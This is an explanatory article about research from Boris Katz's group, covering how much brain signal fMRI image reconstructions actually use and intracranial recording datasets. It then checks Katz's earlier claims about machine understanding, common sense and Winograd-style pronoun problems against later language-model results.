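In one popular line of research, scientists reconstruct what a person is looking at. The person views photographs in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, or voxels. A program translates the recording into the internal code of an image generator, which then produces a picture. The pictures can closely resemble the original photographs.

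An image generator has learned what photographs look like, so it may need only a little information from a brain recording to produce a convincing one. Pictures reconstructed from recordings could therefore improve because the generators improve, without any progress in reading the brain. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the recording these reconstruction methods need.

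They squeezed each recording through a bottleneck. In a method that uses about 14,000 voxels, for example, they compressed the recording to 50 numbers and made the method work from those. For each bottleneck size L, they looked for the compression g that gives the best total score:

maximise Σ s(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the recording for picture i, f is the reconstruction method, yᵢ is the original picture, and s measures how similar the reconstruction is to the original. Repeating this for different values of L shows how quickly the results improve as more information gets through.

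They also worked out a floor and a ceiling for each image method. They found the floor by replacing the brain recordings with random noise, and the ceiling by giving the generator the correct code for the original picture, as if the program had decoded the brain recordings perfectly.

With only 50 numbers, a method called BrainDiffuser kept most of its performance. How much depended on the measure of similarity:

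- 75 per cent on DreamSim, a measure designed to reflect human judgements
- 95 per cent on CLIP, which compares the content of the pictures
- 100 per cent on SSIM, which compares their local structure
- 89 per cent on the correlation between their pixels

The method uses only a few broad patterns in the recording. About 16 patterns accounted for nearly all the variation in the 50 numbers, compared with more than 2,000 for the original recordings. Each of the 50 numbers is a weighted sum of voxels, so this doesn't mean that 50 voxels would be enough.

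The floor was also high. On the CLIP measure, BrainDiffuser scored about 0.48 from noise, and its ceiling was only 0.88. Without these two figures, a reader could easily overestimate how much the brain recording contributed to a score of 0.7.

Most of the useful signal came from the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. With larger bottlenecks, the method relied more on the same areas and hardly drew on new ones. Small bottlenecks could carry information about brightness and contrast, but identifying the kind of object in the picture required larger ones.

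The team also tested one method for language, which tries to reconstruct the words that someone hears or imagines, but its results were much weaker. In one example, the speaker talked about a woman with a cool job washing dogs. Using the full recording, the program wrote about a woman with a psychology degree. Both passages mention college, but the program's version is fluent mainly because a language model wrote it.

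With 1,000 numbers, this method recovered only half of its performance on one measure, and 20 to 26 per cent on two others. This doesn't necessarily mean that it makes better use of the brain than the image methods do, because its scores were so close to those from noise that there was little performance to lose. Mayo and colleagues warn that the bottleneck size can be misleading in such cases.

They tested three methods, all with fMRI, and only one simple type of compression. Other methods might use more of the signal. Their main recommendation, which holds either way, is that anyone who publishes reconstructions should also publish the floor, the ceiling where there is one, and the results at different bottleneck sizes. Katz is the second-to-last author, before Barbu.

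### Recordings from inside the skull

fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which take seconds, while a speaker can say several words in one second. Electrodes inside the skull are much faster, though doctors implant them only in patients who need them for medical reasons. Christopher Wang, who also worked on ObjectNet and *BrainBits*, has led much of the group's research on these recordings.

*Brain Treebank* (2024), by Wang, Katz, Barbu and ten others, is a large collection of brain recordings from people exposed to natural language. A treebank is a set of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, so researchers can use the collection to look for connections between grammar and brain activity. The group has also developed programs, including BrainBERT (2023) and the Population Transformer (2025), that learn general patterns from brain recordings.

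*Neuroprobe* (2025), led by Andrii Zahorodnii, addresses evaluation. Like *Brain Treebank*, it deals with recordings from inside the skull and with natural stimuli rather than isolated laboratory ones. Katz is seventh of its eight authors, and the neuroscientist Ila Fiete is last.

Katz's group has also recently studied the design of neural networks. In 2024 Vighnesh Subramaniam, Katz, Barbu and four colleagues published *Training the Untrainable*, on helping one network learn by making its internal activity resemble another's. *Network of Theseus* followed in December 2025, again with Subramaniam as first author, and was Katz's newest paper in dblp as of April 2026. Its name comes from the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank, which suggests a network whose parts change one at a time. Katz is third of five authors and Brian Cheung is last,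 so Katz may have had a smaller part in it than in the parser or ObjectNet.

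## What has Katz said about machine understanding, and how has it held up?

Katz set out his views on machine understanding most fully in a 2015 lecture at CBMM's summer school and in his March 2019 interview with Knight. Both came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so he was judging much weaker systems than today's.

### The 2015 lecture

Katz began with scene recognition. A person looking at a photograph of a street can pick out the street lamps, name a famous building and tell what the people are doing. They can also guess what happened just before and what will happen next. Katz told the students that machines were "pretty bad" even at the simpler of these tasks.

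He thought this was partly because machines didn't know what usually happens in the world. To show how people use such knowledge, he played a very blurry video. Someone in the audience said it showed a person talking on the phone and then working on a computer. Katz then played the sharp version, and the audience laughed at the mistake. The viewer had filled in the blur with what people normally do, and Katz said it would be extraordinary if a machine could make a mistake like that.

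Another example was a picture of a sports match with the question "Who is winning, yellow or red?" The viewer has to know that "yellow" and "red" mean the competitors wearing those colours, that spectators in red don't count, and that the person on the floor is probably losing. Katz proposed giving machines some of this knowledge in English, using START to turn sentences into ternary expressions that a vision program could consult, but he stressed that language was only a partial answer.

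Katz also wanted the students to take claims of superhuman performance "with a grain of salt". A five-dollar calculator multiplies better than any person, and a program that is better than people at telling 20 breeds of dog apart hasn't solved vision. He applied the same caution to Watson, which he considered a great piece of engineering. It had answered "Toronto" in the *Jeopardy!* category "US cities", and he said its success had brought nobody "even an inch closer" to understanding human intelligence.

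Katz's biggest complaint about learning systems was that they could give good results without anyone knowing why. He wanted them to explain their conclusions in words. Today's language models will do this when asked, but the explanations may not be true. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* that nothing in a model's training forces its explanation to match what happened inside it. Her group has found more agreement between the two than she expected and is trying to learn why.

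### The 2019 interview

In his interview with Knight, Katz called virtual assistants "so incredibly stupid". He was proud of having helped to create them and almost embarrassed that people took them for intelligent. According to the headline, he thinks they are "doomed" without a new approach to AI, but he didn't use that word in any of his answers or predict that the assistants would disappear.

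Katz thought some of the progress in machine learning was inflated. He said all the ideas were 20 to 25 years old, and engineers had since done a great job of making them work. He was only partly right about the ideas' age. Neural networks and next-word prediction are old, but the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, dates from 2017.

His more important criticism was that these methods can seem intelligent because they are good at finding regularities and people say the same things over and over. Predictive text may look clever, he said, but "it's just counting words and numbers".

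That was a reasonable description of simple predictive text, but it doesn't fit later models, which can answer questions nobody has asked before. Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa gives an example in the university's *Does AI understand?* Someone asks in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball and a stove pot on some grass. Language models get this right, though the question was presumably not in their training data.

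Mathematics provides even stronger evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A model can't help with such a problem just by repeating what people have already written.

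Knight also asked about OpenAI's new language model, GPT-2. Katz found its writing "very impressive indeed" but wasn't sure what anyone learned from it. He thought its sentences were locally coherent because of the huge amount of training.

### The book and the red box

Katz explained why common sense matters by imagining a robot helping someone pack. The person says that a book won't go into the red box "because it is too small". The word "it" refers to the box, but would refer to the book if the last word were "big".

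Grammar can't settle this, because the two sentences have the same structure and either a book or a box can be small or big. The listener has to know something about packing. Roughly speaking, the book fits only if

size of book ≤ size of box

If the book doesn't fit in the box, "too small" must describe the box and "too big" must describe the book. People work this out without noticing. Katz said that such cases often depend on a deep understanding of the world, including intuitive physics, cause and effect, and other people's beliefs and intentions. He said this understanding was "currently beyond the reach of our machines".

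His example closely resembles the best-known item in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. Levesque's sentence is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the program gets one of the pair at random. A crude rule like "choose the nearest noun" works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it scores 50 per cent on average. Levesque also wanted to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" wouldn't qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

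Katz was right about the machines when he gave the interview. The best of six programs in a 2016 competition got 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun problems. In 2018, programs based on the language model BERT did no better on a version of the challenge than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

Scores then rose quickly. In May 2019, two months after the interview, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences. Another team reached 90.1 per cent that November, compared with around 95 per cent for people. Both teams used language models first trained on large amounts of text, the approach Katz doubted.

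Kocijan and colleagues don't think this success demonstrated common sense. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Scores also fell significantly when researchers corrected for flaws in the tests and the scoring. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques and leave the problem of understanding unsolved.

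Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine needs common sense to interpret a pronoun just because people seem to use it. If they are right, Katz's example was also a poor test of the understanding he had in mind.

But it has become harder to dismiss the models' success as a trick that works on one kind of sentence. In 2022 the same authors suggested broader tests, such as answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, and chatbots now routinely do both.

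### What models still get wrong

The best current evidence for Katz's doubts comes from vision. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, some with pictures and some without. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

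The questions come in groups of four close variants. The team built each group around a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots and isn't a sample of everyday questions.

The best five of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a group, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Small error rates add up over several answers. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, it has about an 89 per cent chance of getting four in a row (0.97⁴).

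Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. Counting mugs is much like answering "How many men in the picture?", a question from Katz's 2015 lecture.

Still, "pretty bad" is no longer a fair description of the best models. The 73 per cent is a share of all errors, including those of smaller and cheaper models, and doesn't measure how often a model misreads a picture. The exam also has only 16 questions on common sense and basic physics, and 8 on cause and effect. The team was looking for questions that models fail, so it may have included few in these areas because it found few, though it could have had other reasons.

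These results are awkward for Katz's larger argument. He thought studying language apart from the senses might have made the problem harder. But models became fluent by learning mainly from text, and vision is now one of their weaker points.

His 2015 proposal to give vision systems knowledge of the world through language has held up better. Models now use what they have learned from text to interpret pictures, though the text comes from enormous collections of writing rather than sentences prepared for START.

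### Learning like a child

Katz told Knight that nobody leaves a baby in a crib with an encyclopedia and expects it to learn the language. Babies touch and see things, and eventually hear people talk about them. Each sense adds to what the others provide, and he thought this combination made understanding possible.

Katz was right that children learn very differently from language models. Children can learn a language from around 100 million words, while models need trillions, according to *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026), an Information Bottleneck podcast interview with the researcher Tal Linzen. Even one trillion is 10,000 times as many. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, gives a smaller ratio of about 1,000 to 1 for a typical 13-year-old. At ChatGPT's rate, a person would need 92,000 years to learn a language, according to *Brains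 over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

There is also some evidence that sight and speech together can make up for a lack of data. In 2024, Scientific American reported on a model that learned from 61 hours of video and transcribed speech, recorded by a camera that a child called Sam wore on his head between the ages of six and 25 months. The model learned to match some nouns to the right images, which is still a long way from learning a language. Its general approach is the same as that of the captioned-video parser from Katz's group.

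Machines might still be able to learn from text alone, even though children couldn't, because a machine can read far more than any child will ever hear. The comparison with children shows that language models learn inefficiently, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Katz drew.

He also predicted that "real progress" would come only when AI researchers started working with people in other fields, and he wanted AI to build on developmental psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience. If he meant progress in what machines can do, he was largely wrong, because most of the gains since 2019 have come from larger models and more training. Some researchers do work the way he recommended. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a contest to train language models more efficiently, where a popular approach is to start with the simplest texts, much as teachers do with children.

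If he meant progress in understanding human intelligence, his prediction may still be right. Linzen discusses a surprising finding that as language models get better at predicting the next word, they represent how people process language less accurately. This supports Katz's doubts about what could be learned from GPT-2. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, likewise argues that intelligence involves far more than language, since young children and animals learn quickly without it.

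*How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) suggests that researchers may be able to learn something about human intelligence from the models after all. If training on language gives a machine such wide-ranging abilities, language may also contribute more to human intelligence than many cognitive scientists have assumed.

### What would count as real understanding?

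Katz told Knight that machine learning "will not solve the problem of real understanding". Unlike his remarks about pronouns, this claim can't be checked without a definition of real understanding.

One option is to define understanding by the abilities Katz listed, such as common sense and reasoning about cause and effect. Researchers can test these, and machines have improved at them a great deal since 2019. Another option is to define it as requiring a humanlike connection to the world. The philosopher Cheryl Chen says in Harvard's article that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. On that definition, a model trained only on text doesn't understand, however good its answers are.

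The strongest reply is that predicting text well enough requires understanding. Suppose a model has to continue "The book wouldn't fit in the red box, so she looked for a bigger". The next word is much more likely to be "box" than "book". To get this right reliably, in many sentences it has never seen, the model needs something inside it that functions as knowledge of sizes and containers. Understanding may be the best way to predict the next word. Anyone who says the model still doesn't really understand should be able to name something else it can't do.

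Pavlick doesn't take a side on whether models think, but some of her points in Quanta Magazine support this reply. She sees understanding as several things rather than one, and suspects that part of what people mean by "really understand" is being human. She also thinks "just math" is a weak reason to dismiss a model, because many scientists who study the mind expect to explain it computationally too.

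The reply is a good answer to Katz's remark about counting words, but it doesn't show that every correct answer comes from a coherent picture of the world. Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on directions around Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99 per cent of the time. When they reconstructed the map that its routes implied, they found invented streets and jumps across Central Park. The model was built for a single purpose and wasn't a chatbot, but the result shows that a model can score highly and still have a confused picture of the world.

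### What he hasn't said

Katz doesn't appear to have commented publicly, in English or Russian, on whether ChatGPT and later models have changed his mind. He is also not known to have made any statement on AI safety, regulation or existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future). When Knight asked him about GPT-2 and mentioned that it was supposedly "dangerous", Katz discussed only how it worked and what could be learned from it. His doubts about machine understanding don't imply a view on the danger, since a program could do harm without understanding anything.
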